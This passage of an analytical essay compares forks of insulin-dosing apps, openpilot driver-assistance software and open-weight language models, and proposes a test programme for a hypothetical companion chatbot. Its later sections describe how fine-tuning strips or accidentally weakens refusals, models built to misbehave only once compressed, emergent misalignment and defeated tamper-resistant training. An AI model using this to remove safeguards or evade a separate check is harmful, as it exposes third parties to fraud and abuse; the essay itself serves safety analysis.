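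Some variants go further, such as Mountrcg's version of iAPS, which can sharply raise the background insulin rate for a short time after a user takes insulin before a meal. It can also replace a zero rate with a small one to reduce the risk of ketoacidosis, although oref1 relies on a zero rate to protect against low blood sugar after automatic boluses. Mountrcg calls the software highly experimental and leaves its main dosing feature off by default. The developer also contributes to Trio, so some of the community's experimenters are also its reviewers.

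The best-documented failure happened despite precautions. In November 2023, iAPS 2.2.7 included new code meant to prevent Omnipod error 49. According to Loop and Learn, a logic mistake in the same release could trigger that error while a user was setting up a new pump. Developers fixed it in the development branch almost immediately, but the fix did not reach the main branch until 30 December, 38 days after the faulty code did. Separate branches protect ordinary users from untested changes, but they can also delay an urgent repair.

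Loop and Learn's warning listed the affected versions and dates, and explained how users could check whether they had the fix. Such a notice helps people repair a known fault, but doesn't show how often the software harms anyone. Oliver and colleagues, some of whom worked for diabetes device companies, wrote that severe lows had "without doubt" occurred among users of home-built systems, and that there was no formal way to report them. They wanted a shared register that would also record why people stopped using the software. AAPS users can now send log files to developers when they suspect a fault, but this is not a shared register of that kind.

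### Why a chatbot is harder to check

OpenAPS's designers avoided complicated machine learning. Their program calculates the same dose whenever it is given the same data and settings, and a reviewer can check the calculation by hand. If the volunteers looking after Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, fine-tuned its model, they might change billions of weights at once. A reviewer comparing the old and new files would learn only that the weights had changed.

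An insulin program also produces a number, which a few lines of code can limit. Text can't be limited this way because whether it is safe depends on context. For example, "You don't need them any more" might be good advice about cigarettes but terrible advice about antidepressants. A filter for replies has to take that context into account, and it may itself be a model that makes mistakes.

Dosing errors also tend to show up sooner than harm from Juniper's advice. A glucose sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and a bad dose usually affects the readings within a few hours. If Juniper persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his only friend, the harm may develop over months, outside the conversation, and he may thank Juniper for the advice. When something goes wrong, a pump can return to its programmed background rate. Juniper could switch to a fixed message with a crisis number, but someone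 in distress might take that as a rejection.

Chatbots are easier to test in one respect. Juniper's volunteers could run thousands of conversations overnight on a rented computer without endangering anyone, whereas insulin developers have to simulate a human body or try the software on a real one. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, but only for conversations like the ones tested.

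### A minimum test programme for a forked model

Juniper's volunteers should start by saving a baseline, an exact copy of the system that they never alter. It should include the weights, system instructions, filters and settings, along with a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can confirm nothing has changed. They also need to decide which old behaviours are worth keeping, since matching the baseline perfectly would preserve its faults.

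They should then run the same full set of safety tests on the baseline and on every new version, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The tests should cover self-harm, medical advice, sexual content involving minors and encouragement of delusions. They should also include ordinary sadness, so volunteers notice if Juniper starts sending everyone to a crisis line.

Suppose the old version fails 8 of 400 test conversations and the new one fails 20. The new version fixes three of the old failures but fails 15 conversations that the old one passed. If the update made no real difference, each of those 18 changes would have been equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The chance of 15 or more new failures would then be about 0.4%, so the volunteers should reject the update. Some failures, such as a reply that explains a method of suicide, should block a release on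 their own, even if the total has improved.

The next step is adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make Juniper behave badly. Testers should make many attempts and hold long conversations, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply after an hour of role-play. The volunteers should include former users who know Juniper's habits and outsiders with no attachment to it. Each successful attack should become a permanent test for later versions.

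Volunteers could model a staged release on AndroidAPS. At first, only reviewers would see the new version's replies, while the old version kept answering users. This is like an insulin app that makes suggestions but can't act on them. A small group of informed adults could try the new version next, then all adults. Teenagers should come last, if the volunteers admit them at all. The volunteers can enforce this order only on a shared server.

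Finally, users need a simple way to report harm, and somebody has to read the reports and be able to withdraw a version. Public notices should identify the affected versions, as Loop and Learn's did, without exposing anyone's conversations. The volunteers should also record how many people use each version so they can calculate a rate of harm.

Volunteers with an open-weight model can already do much of this checking with free tools. UK AISI's Inspect runs repeatable tests on language models. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to hold long conversations with the model under test and another to score the results. The open-weight safety model that OpenAI released the same year can check replies against a policy the volunteers write. People still need to review a sample of the scores, because the scoring model can miss the same problems as the model it scores.

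| Step | What outsiders can do now | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Save and fingerprint the weights, instructions and settings | Parts the maker never released, and its original test results |
| Repeatable tests | Run their own and public tests in Inspect | The maker's private tests and pass marks |
| Adversarial testing | Combine Petri with human testers | Records of attacks on the original service |
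| Staged release | Compare versions on a shared server | Control over copies that people run at home |
| Incident reporting | Collect reports and publish notices | The maker's past incidents and staff on call |

The missing training data makes some of these tests less reliable. A model may have been trained on a public test's questions, so a good score could partly reflect memorization. Volunteers can reduce this problem by writing new tests and keeping some private. Tracing an unwanted behavior to its source is harder, because they can't search the original data for the examples that caused it.

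The maker's usage records would be even more useful, because they show what people actually said to Juniper and how often a conversation became dangerous. Volunteers could ask former users to donate old chats, much as AndroidAPS users can share their data for research. The volunteers would have to remove private details and seek out people who left because Juniper upset them, since those people are the least likely to donate their chats.

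## What forks of driver-assistance software may not change

Insulin software can work without complicated machine learning, but openpilot, a free driver-assistance program, depends on a neural network, which is made of weights like a chatbot's. Its maker, comma.ai, publishes the code, and outsiders have made many forks. Comma.ai is still in business, so openpilot isn't abandoned. But the company lets outsiders replace the model and much of the other software while trying to keep a few safeguards fixed. A community that inherited an AI system might want to do the same.

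Most modern cars accept electronic commands for steering, acceleration and braking, as comma.ai explains in *What is openpilot?*, and openpilot sends its own commands over the same network. Owners buy a $999 device with cameras and a computer, fix it to the windscreen and plug it into the car. According to the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars but only steering on others, where the car's own cruise control does the braking. The driver has to watch the road in both cases.

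In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, asked comma.ai how its first device worked and what made it safe. The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the device before delivering any, and comma.ai published the software, openpilot, about a month later.

### A small program between the model and the car

Comma.ai sets two main safety requirements on its documentation page *Safety*. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by braking or pressing cancel, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. A small program enforces both. It runs on the panda, a separate device that openpilot's commands must pass through to reach the car's network.

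When the panda starts up, it sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode, according to comma.ai's guide to its car-interface code, *opendbc*. The panda then passes on driving commands only while the driver has cruise control switched on, and pressing the brake withdraws that permission immediately. Its safety code also limits the commands, but doesn't judge whether a maneuver is a good idea, so it can be simple enough to test thoroughly. Comma.ai tests this code for every supported type of car and requires the tests to run every line. The tests can still miss a limit that someone set too high.

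In the blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai concluded that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" and invited developers to experiment with the models, controls, display and even sensors, as long as they did not change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

Suppose a fork's developer installs a new driving model. On a motorway, the model misidentifies the edge of an exit as its own lane and outputs a command for 180 units of steering force, in a car whose safety code allows 100 (both figures are invented). Openpilot converts the command into a message for the steering motor and sends it to the panda. The program there checks that cruise control is on and the driver hasn't braked. Both are true, so it may pass on commands. It then compares 180 with 100 and blocks the message, regardless of which model produced the command or why.

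If the model's command had been for 90 units, the message would have gone through and the car would have begun to steer towards the exit. Comma.ai sets the steering limits so that a car takes at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has just over 90 centimetres on each side, so it could reach the line in slightly less than 0.9 seconds. A driver who is watching the road may be able to correct it in time. If she brakes, the panda will block the next command even if it is for only 10 units.

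However, the panda can't supply a command that the model didn't send. If the model fails to detect a parked lorry, it may send no unusual commands, and the panda has nothing to block. Comma.ai accepted this in its blog post, arguing that in a system supervised by a driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option", but that is true only if the driver has seen the lorry.

### Watching the driver

Openpilot points a camera at the driver. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) describes a version that showed a warning on the screen when the driver looked away for more than two seconds. After six seconds, openpilot began to slow the car gently.

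Driver monitoring is easier to weaken than the steering limits because it runs with the rest of openpilot, outside the panda's safety program. A developer who finds the warnings annoying could change six seconds to sixty without editing that program. Driver monitoring also uses its own model to interpret the camera images. Comma.ai's statement about the neural network is therefore right about the brake pedal and the steering limits, but not about the driver's attention, which the company lists first among its safety principles.

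Openpilot can do less about a distracted driver in some cars than in others. 汽车商业评论 points out that where openpilot controls only the steering, it may only be able to sound a warning or stop steering, and that suddenly losing steering assistance at high speed can itself be dangerous.

### Comma.ai's rules and two forks

Comma.ai prohibits developers of forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, acceleration or braking. Developers may change the safety code, but the fork then loses the right to use the openpilot trademark, even if it passes every test. They must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their changes and make sure all the tests pass. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans its developers and users from the company's servers.

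Sunnypilot's developers have adopted these rules for their fork. Their *Prohibited Safety Modifications* says that anyone who breaks comma.ai's policy will lose access to both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels. It also describes some banned changes more concretely. For example, a fork must not keep controlling the car's speed after the driver presses the brake, or resume control automatically when the driver releases it.

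Apilot, a fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, offers the second of those features by letting users set cruise control to switch back on when they release the brake. With no car ahead, it does this above a chosen speed and holds the car at its current speed. This saves drivers from pressing a button in heavy traffic. But if a driver braked because a child was standing at the kerb, then released the brake to let the car keep slowing, the car would hold its speed instead.

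Apilot's developer warns on the project page that comma.ai lists the fork as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and various convenience features. The developer also warns that comma.ai will ban devices that upload data while running Apilot, holds users responsible for any accident, and advises anyone with doubts to install the official version. According to the page, letting Apilot control the speed on cars with standard wiring turns off the carmaker's automatic emergency braking. These warnings allow an informed choice only for owners who read them, not for people in other cars or on the pavement.

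The ban is fairly mild, since the car will still drive. Users mainly lose comma.ai's online services, such as storage for recordings of their drives, and openpilot lets them turn off data collection anyway. Losing the use of the trademark probably matters more to a developer who wants strangers to trust the fork.

### What the crash reports show

Neither comma.ai's published rules nor reporting on openpilot's crashes includes a count of the forks that comply with those rules. The crashes provide some evidence about what goes wrong, but they do not yet show whether forks are more dangerous than the official software.

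On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that it concerns five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and eleven were injured. The agency's early review suggested that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". NHTSA also plans to evaluate the safeguards, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026). It has not found a defect so far.

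At least one of the fatal crashes probably involved a fork. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. Comma.ai told NHTSA that the device seemed to be running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a TechCrunch report, identified the software as FrogPilot.

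This doesn't show that FrogPilot's developers caused the crash. A fork can keep the original project's driving model and most of its code, and comma.ai warns that a motionless vehicle in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control. The company also deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. This protects people if the system brakes for a false alarm on a busy road, but it also prevents the sudden stop that a parked car may require. The fault might lie in code that FrogPilot inherited, in something its developers changed, or in the car's own cruise control. Castillo (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* that the agency also wants to know whether drivers were using forks. Investigators will have to establish for each crash what software was running and which parts of the car it controlled.

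According to 汽车商业评论, citing a police report and legal documents relayed by Honda, the driver of a 2020 Accord in Missouri had set the cruise control to 80 miles an hour and fallen asleep before hitting the vehicle ahead. It isn't yet clear whether driver monitoring was on, whether it detected that the driver was asleep, or what openpilot did next.

As reported, all five crashes look more like a failure to respond than a violent command that the panda should have blocked. That pattern would be expected if the panda's limits work and the remaining danger comes from what they don't cover. But it is weak evidence that the limits work, because nobody reports the swerves that the panda prevented.

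Carmakers that maintain their own systems have the same problem. The NTSB (2026), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found weaknesses in driver monitoring when it examined fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one of the crashes two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. If a large carmaker can miss a fatal crash, a fork's volunteers are likely to miss some too.

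To compare forks with the official version, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with each. Comma.ai advertises more than 400 million miles on its website, but public reports on the investigation don't divide that total between openpilot and its forks.

### What would outlast comma.ai

Openpilot's design is fairly strong evidence that a developer can replace the driving model completely without changing the limit on steering, because the limit is in the safety code, not the model's weights. To weaken the limit, someone has to change or bypass that code.

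Comma.ai also gives developers reasons not to change that code, and some of those reasons would disappear if the company closed. The table shows what would probably happen in that case.

| Protection | After comma.ai closed |
|---|---|
| Limits in the panda | Would keep working on existing devices until an owner installed different safety code |
| Safety tests | Anyone could still run them, but nobody could insist on it |
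| Limits for new cars | Volunteers could write them, without comma.ai's final check |
| Openpilot trademark | A buyer could enforce it, or ignore it |
| Ban from comma.ai's servers | Would end when the servers shut down |
| Sunnypilot's own bans | Would last as long as sunnypilot's developers enforced them |

The safety limits for new cars might deteriorate first. Volunteers already do most of the work of adapting openpilot to new cars, but comma.ai does the final safety and quality checks. Without the company, nobody might notice if a volunteer set a steering limit too high for a new model. The tests would be little help if the same volunteer had written the wrong limit into them.

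Sunnypilot's developers have the best chance of preserving the rules, since they already exclude people who break them. They would have to adopt comma.ai's policy as their own and decide what to do when it didn't fit a new car or feature. They would have no power over Apilot's users, who need neither sunnypilot's channels nor comma.ai's servers.

### A separate check on a language model

A language model that can take actions could have a check much like the panda. If the volunteers who inherited Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, let it order groceries and send messages, they could put a separate program between the model and those services. The program, not the model, would hold the passwords. It might allow only orders from one shop, up to $20 a day, and messages to people the user had approved.

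If fine-tuning later made Juniper reckless and it tried to spend $500, the program would block the order. The volunteers could test the program line by line and keep it unchanged however many times they replaced the model. This works only if the model has no other way to reach the shop. If it could run its own code on the same computer, it might find the passwords or change the limit.

The program would still approve harmful orders that stayed within its limits. Juniper could buy $20 worth of wine every day for a man who was trying to stop drinking. The volunteers could ban alcohol, but they would have to anticipate each such case.

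They could also keep a content filter separate from the model, so that fine-tuning Juniper wouldn't alter it. But such a filter is more like openpilot's driver monitoring than the panda, because it has to classify messages by their meaning and someone could weaken it by changing a threshold. A new version of Juniper might also phrase a harmful reply in a way that is new to the filter.

Permissions and spending limits cannot stop harmful advice in plain text. Juniper can agree with a frightened man that his sister is poisoning him without using a tool or spending money. Openpilot's designers could count on the driver to brake when the car did something wrong, but Juniper's bad advice does harm by convincing the person who would have to overrule it.

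Anyone who runs Juniper at home can also remove the check. With openpilot this takes some skill, because Comma.ai disables certain unrestricted modes in the panda software it releases, and people have to compile and install a version that includes them. Juniper's user might only need to connect the model directly to the shop. A separate check therefore protects people who want to keep it, but it can't restrain the owner of the computer. A limit that somebody else enforces is harder to remove. If the only money Juniper can reach is $20 on a prepaid card, the card company will decline a $500 order whatever software the user has installed.

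## What forks of open-weight models do to safeguards

In openpilot, a new driving model can't raise the steering limit, because the limit sits in a separate program. A chatbot's refusals, however, are part of its weights, so anyone who fine-tunes the model can change them. Some people remove refusals deliberately because they want a model that answers everything. Others train a model for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better Portuguese, and weaken its refusals without noticing. The volunteers who took over Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, could easily damage its safeguards this way, even though they would probably never remove them on purpose.

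### How common stripped models are

A stripped model is a fork whose maker deliberately removed the built-in safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quoted an expert who said removing them takes only internet access and a laptop costing about $400.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of models stripped of their safeguards. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. They also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5, a language model, then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, which blend a stripped model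 with others. A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

People published about 89 original stripped models a month before a simpler tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward.

Other researchers have counted different things:

| Source | Count | What the count covers |
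|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 12,182 | Original stripped models, compressed copies and merges, to early March 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest altered safeguards, to September 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues | About 11,000 | Models found by tracing connections from a small known set, 2025 |
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | Models that carried one of a few common tags in July 2026 |

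The models that 10a Labs found are numerous but make up a small share of all models. Hugging Face had 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the total was about 2.6 million in early March, the models that 10a Labs found made up roughly one in 200.

That total includes original models and every kind of image and speech model, so a single family better shows what forkers do. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. 10a Labs's published percentages imply that about 3,800 of the stripped models and copies it found came from Qwen, or roughly 3% of the derivatives. The great majority of Qwen's forks seem to have a purpose other than removing safeguards.

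The true share could be higher, because a search finds a stripped model only if somebody has advertised the change. A scammer who strips a model for private use has no reason to upload it, and someone who uploads one can give it a name that doesn't reveal the change. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use these models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) called finding them at scale the biggest barrier to studying them in depth. The 10a Labs search also left out private collections and other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope.

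Searches can also overcount. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) included "roleplay" among its search terms, which would catch some harmless storytelling models. A label such as "uncensored" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a model will discuss political topics such as Taiwan or that it will explain how to make a bomb. As an example of the first kind, the company Interpretic AI released a Qwen model in October that no longer censors its answers to political questions in Chinese, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

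### Forks, downloads and users

The number of forks is a poor measure of how many people use them. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of public models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of public models account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Downloads are a better measure of use than forks, but they don't show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new session. Conversely, a developer can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people through an app. The stripped models in that study together had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model. Five accounts supplied about 61% of the stripped models' downloads.

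A few models stripped of their safeguards have since become very popular. When Hugging Face's *Models* page listed about 3.2 million models, three of the first 21 under "trending" were advertised as having had their restrictions removed. One of the three, a fork of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, showed 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for the original.

### What people do with them

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 models modified to remove their safeguards and to five unmodified ones. GPT-5 rated whether each model had complied, and its ratings matched the author's on 99.7% of a sample of 300 replies. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1%, from an earlier preprint of the study.) The gap was especially wide for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, which unmodified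 models almost never supplied but modified ones supplied more than 75% of the time.

The 80% figure applies to 20 selected models, not all 8,608. Sokhansanj chose one from each of several families and favoured larger and newer ones. Some requests tested rules that apply only in the European Union or China, including Chinese rules on social stability, so not every "unsafe" answer would endanger someone.

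*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on Anthropic's September study of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. After the researchers removed its restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In another test, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

10a Labs also looked for software that uses stripped models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the projects, and document-processing tools and cybersecurity tools made up 16% each.

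The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of stripped models, or of their users, are malicious. Many of the projects may have hardly any users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. But the count could miss the most serious cases, because a criminal with a working tool may not want to publish it on GitHub.

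### Why nobody can recall a bad fork

Suppose Juniper's volunteers post a new version on a Friday and discover on Monday that it encourages users to stop taking their medicine. They delete it from their page within minutes, but that doesn't remove the copies already made. Someone has posted a compressed copy under another account, another person has added that copy to a different site, and an app developer has written software that fetches it from there. Several hundred people have the file on their own computers.

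10a Labs found that this kind of copying is routine. People had repackaged each original stripped model an average of 2.4 times. Some models spread much further. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals. A commercial AI service commissioned a stripped model, and hobbyists then published 73 versions of it.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One takes requests from the public and has a partly automated process. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of which were copies of stripped models, so it seems to convert almost anything. The same accounts could also compress a careful community's fork.

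The third account had published 936 compressed copies before it disappeared from Hugging Face. According to 10a Labs, copies derived from its work are still circulating. Removing a stripped model also does little if the person who made it can post another. Stokel-Walker reported that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but that the same creator still had other stripped models on the site. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The company did not explain why it removed the GLM-5.3 version but left similar models up.

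The developers of AndroidAPS, the insulin app, can make an old version stop adjusting insulin after its expiry date. Model weights can't expire this way because they are data, not a program. Juniper's volunteers could put an expiry date in their chat app, but people could load the same weights into a different app. A public warning would help only those who knew which version they had. Compressing a model changes the file's digital fingerprint, so users of a compressed copy couldn't match its fingerprint to the one in the volunteers' notice.

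Because a few accounts dominate the copying, careful volunteers who discover a mistake early can ask those accounts to withdraw the faulty version or replace it with the repaired one. Someone who, on principle, shares models stripped of safeguards may refuse, but an account that converts everything has little reason to keep distributing a version its makers have disowned. Withdrawing or replacing the faulty version would reduce new downloads but wouldn't affect copies people already have.

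### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A small version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 0.3% of their harmful requests before they trained it on Alpaca, a standard collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and 16.1% afterwards. A likely reason is that nearly every example in such a collection shows the model doing what it was asked, so training makes the model more likely to comply.

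The damage can also extend to subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended violence or said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. When the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security class, the effect disappeared.

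Flawed code is unusual training data, but volunteers could collect some without knowing it. If they fine-tuned Juniper to help users with programming and tested only its programming, they would miss how its conversations about loneliness had changed.

Model makers can also weaken safeguards when they fine-tune. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on answers generated by its much larger R1 model. In Sokhansanj's test, the resulting model complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while none of the other four unmodified models exceeded 18%. This fits the pattern of accidental loss, though Sokhansanj did not set out to compare the model before and after DeepSeek's training.

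Moderate compression seems less harmful. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) found that models kept most of their trustworthiness when compressed to four bits per weight, a common size for home use. Compressing them further, or deleting half the weights, did more damage. Sokhansanj found no consistent relationship between the precision of a model's weights and its compliance with unsafe requests, but most of the models in that comparison had already lost their safeguards.

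A compressed copy of a model can behave very differently from the full-size version that somebody tested. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues deliberately built models that seemed normal at full size but misbehaved once compressed. In the most extreme case, the share of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points. An honest volunteer is very unlikely to cause such a change by accident, but a community that accepts weights from a stranger should test the compressed version, since most people will run that one at home.

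Merging carries a different risk, because hobbyists often blend several models to combine their strengths, and one of them may be a stripped model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging techniques pass on unsafe behaviour as well as skills. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge, and it refused fewer requests than a stripped model used to make it. A volunteer who wanted to give Juniper a livelier writing style might add a storytelling model without knowing that someone had removed its refusals two forks earlier.

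Nobody knows how often published forks lose safeguards by accident. The searches that find stripped models rely on labels, and people don't label accidental losses. Models with such losses could easily outnumber the stripped ones. If one in ten of Qwen's other derivatives had lost some of its safety training, there would be about 11,000 of them, nearly three times the number of Qwen forks and copies that 10a Labs classed as stripped. Most would probably still refuse most dangerous requests, but their users would have less reason for caution because they would see no sign that the safeguards had changed.

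### Making safeguards harder to lose

One defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which makers apply after the main training. The filtered models performed normally on unrelated subjects.

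Filtering training data has lasted better than refusals because a refusal only hides knowledge the model still has. Makers have begun to use filtering, as OpenAI did for its open-weight models. However, O'Brien's team found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker could give the model the missing papers or connect it to a search engine.

Filtering the training data would help Juniper very little. Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that an ordinary user never needs. A companion chatbot does harm through flattery, bad timing or misplaced agreement, and its maker couldn't prevent these by deleting a particular set of documents. The volunteers also couldn't filter the data, because the company had finished the training before they received the weights.

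Makers can also try to train a model so that its safeguards survive later tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated attempts to remove the safeguards during training and adjusted the weights to make those attempts fail. They reported that the protection withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes as minor as a different random order of training examples, could defeat protections that had looked durable.

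The September 2026 results for GLM-5.3 suggest that the refusals of leading open models are still easy to remove. Some models may resist better than others. The Phi family from Microsoft fell from a 3.5% to a 1.4% share of the modified models in Sokhansanj's study. Sokhansanj thought this might be because Phi's specialised training had embedded the safeguards more deeply, but forkers may simply have preferred other models.

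Even perfect tamper-resistant training would come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Volunteers could apply it to their own fork, but anyone who wanted to remove the model's safeguards would start from the old copy instead.

Restoring safeguards after fine-tuning is much more useful to volunteers. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria tried this in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) by adjusting the fine-tuned models' weights. The share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with one type of fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% with another, and the models kept most of what they had learned from fine-tuning. The method suits people who damaged a safeguard by accident and want it back. They would still have to retest the model, since even the repaired versions gave some harmful answers. The method doesn't protect against someone who wants a model without safeguards, because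 that person can skip the repair or undo it.

### Who bears the harm

A patient who changes insulin software usually tries the change on herself, so she has a strong reason to be careful.

When a fork strips out a model's safeguards, its users can benefit while other people are harmed. The more dangerous the model becomes, the more attractive it is to the users who will do the most harm with it. For example, a fraudster benefits when a model stops refusing to write convincing messages from a victim's bank, and the victim loses her savings. She didn't choose the model and will probably never learn which one wrote the message. She can't report the fault to the person who made the fork, who may not consider it a fault anyway.

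Most people who want fewer refusals are not fraudsters. Sokhansanj's *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) points out that companies sometimes set restrictions so broad that they block legitimate education and political organising. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". A security researcher may need a model that will discuss how malware works, and a novelist may want help with a murder scene without being lectured.

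These users have a fair complaint, but fraudsters can use a published file just as easily. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but that offering ready-made stripped models to everyone was a different matter. The evidence from GitHub supports this distinction. 10a Labs found that new applications using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in stripped models, around when ready-packaged copies became easy to install.

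The risks of a companion like Juniper fall between those of an insulin pump and those of a hacking tool. If a fork gives bad advice, the person talking to it is the most likely to suffer, so volunteers who use it themselves have some reason to keep it safe. But they may be less vulnerable than the people who download their work. A fork that is safe for a 40-year-old programmer who enjoys its bluntness may be dangerous for a 15-year-old who writes to it about hurting herself.

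### Careful forks beside careless ones

Thousands of stripped models exist, but a careful community would not necessarily produce another. Trio's developers made a more heavily reviewed insulin app while iAPS continued separately, and the same can happen with models. The security company Hirundo may be an example. According to anoni.net, it reported in October 2026 that Qwen3-Coder wrote more or less secure code depending on which client the developer's instructions named. Hirundo then released a modified version.

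Interpretic AI also made its fork to correct what it saw as a defect, although the Chinese government might call the same behaviour a safeguard. Both companies measured the original model's problem themselves, and they had an interest in the result because they publish modified versions of the model. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication of either company's measurements and no response from Qwen's developers.

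If a model's weights are already public, a careful fork gives criminals almost nothing new. They can download the original or a copy with the safeguards removed, and a version with better safeguards is no use to them. Objecting to careful forks because of what careless groups do would therefore take away the safer version while the dangerous copies remained available.

However, a careful fork protects only the people who find it and stay with it. A former Juniper user who searched for the name might see a dozen versions, and the most popular could be one that never refuses. To choose well, she would need to know who made each fork, what they had changed and how it had performed in tests. Volunteers can publish this information about their own fork, but they can't require other developers to do the same.

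### Whether abandonment changes the risk

Most of the stripped models came from makers that were still in business, chiefly Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba. The counts therefore show what some people do when they are free to modify a model, but not what happens when its maker disappears.

People don't seem to wait for a maker to close before stripping the safeguards from its models. Sokhansanj found that jumps in the number of modified models tended to follow major new releases. One account that 10a Labs tracked published stripped versions of models from 72 families in 79 days. If a popular open-weight model has been available for a year before its maker closes, somebody has very probably stripped its safeguards already.

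By then, attackers may also have better models to use. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and new open models keep arriving. Once a model's weights are public, its maker's disappearance probably changes little about deliberate misuse, and the extra risk from that model should shrink as newer ones overtake it.

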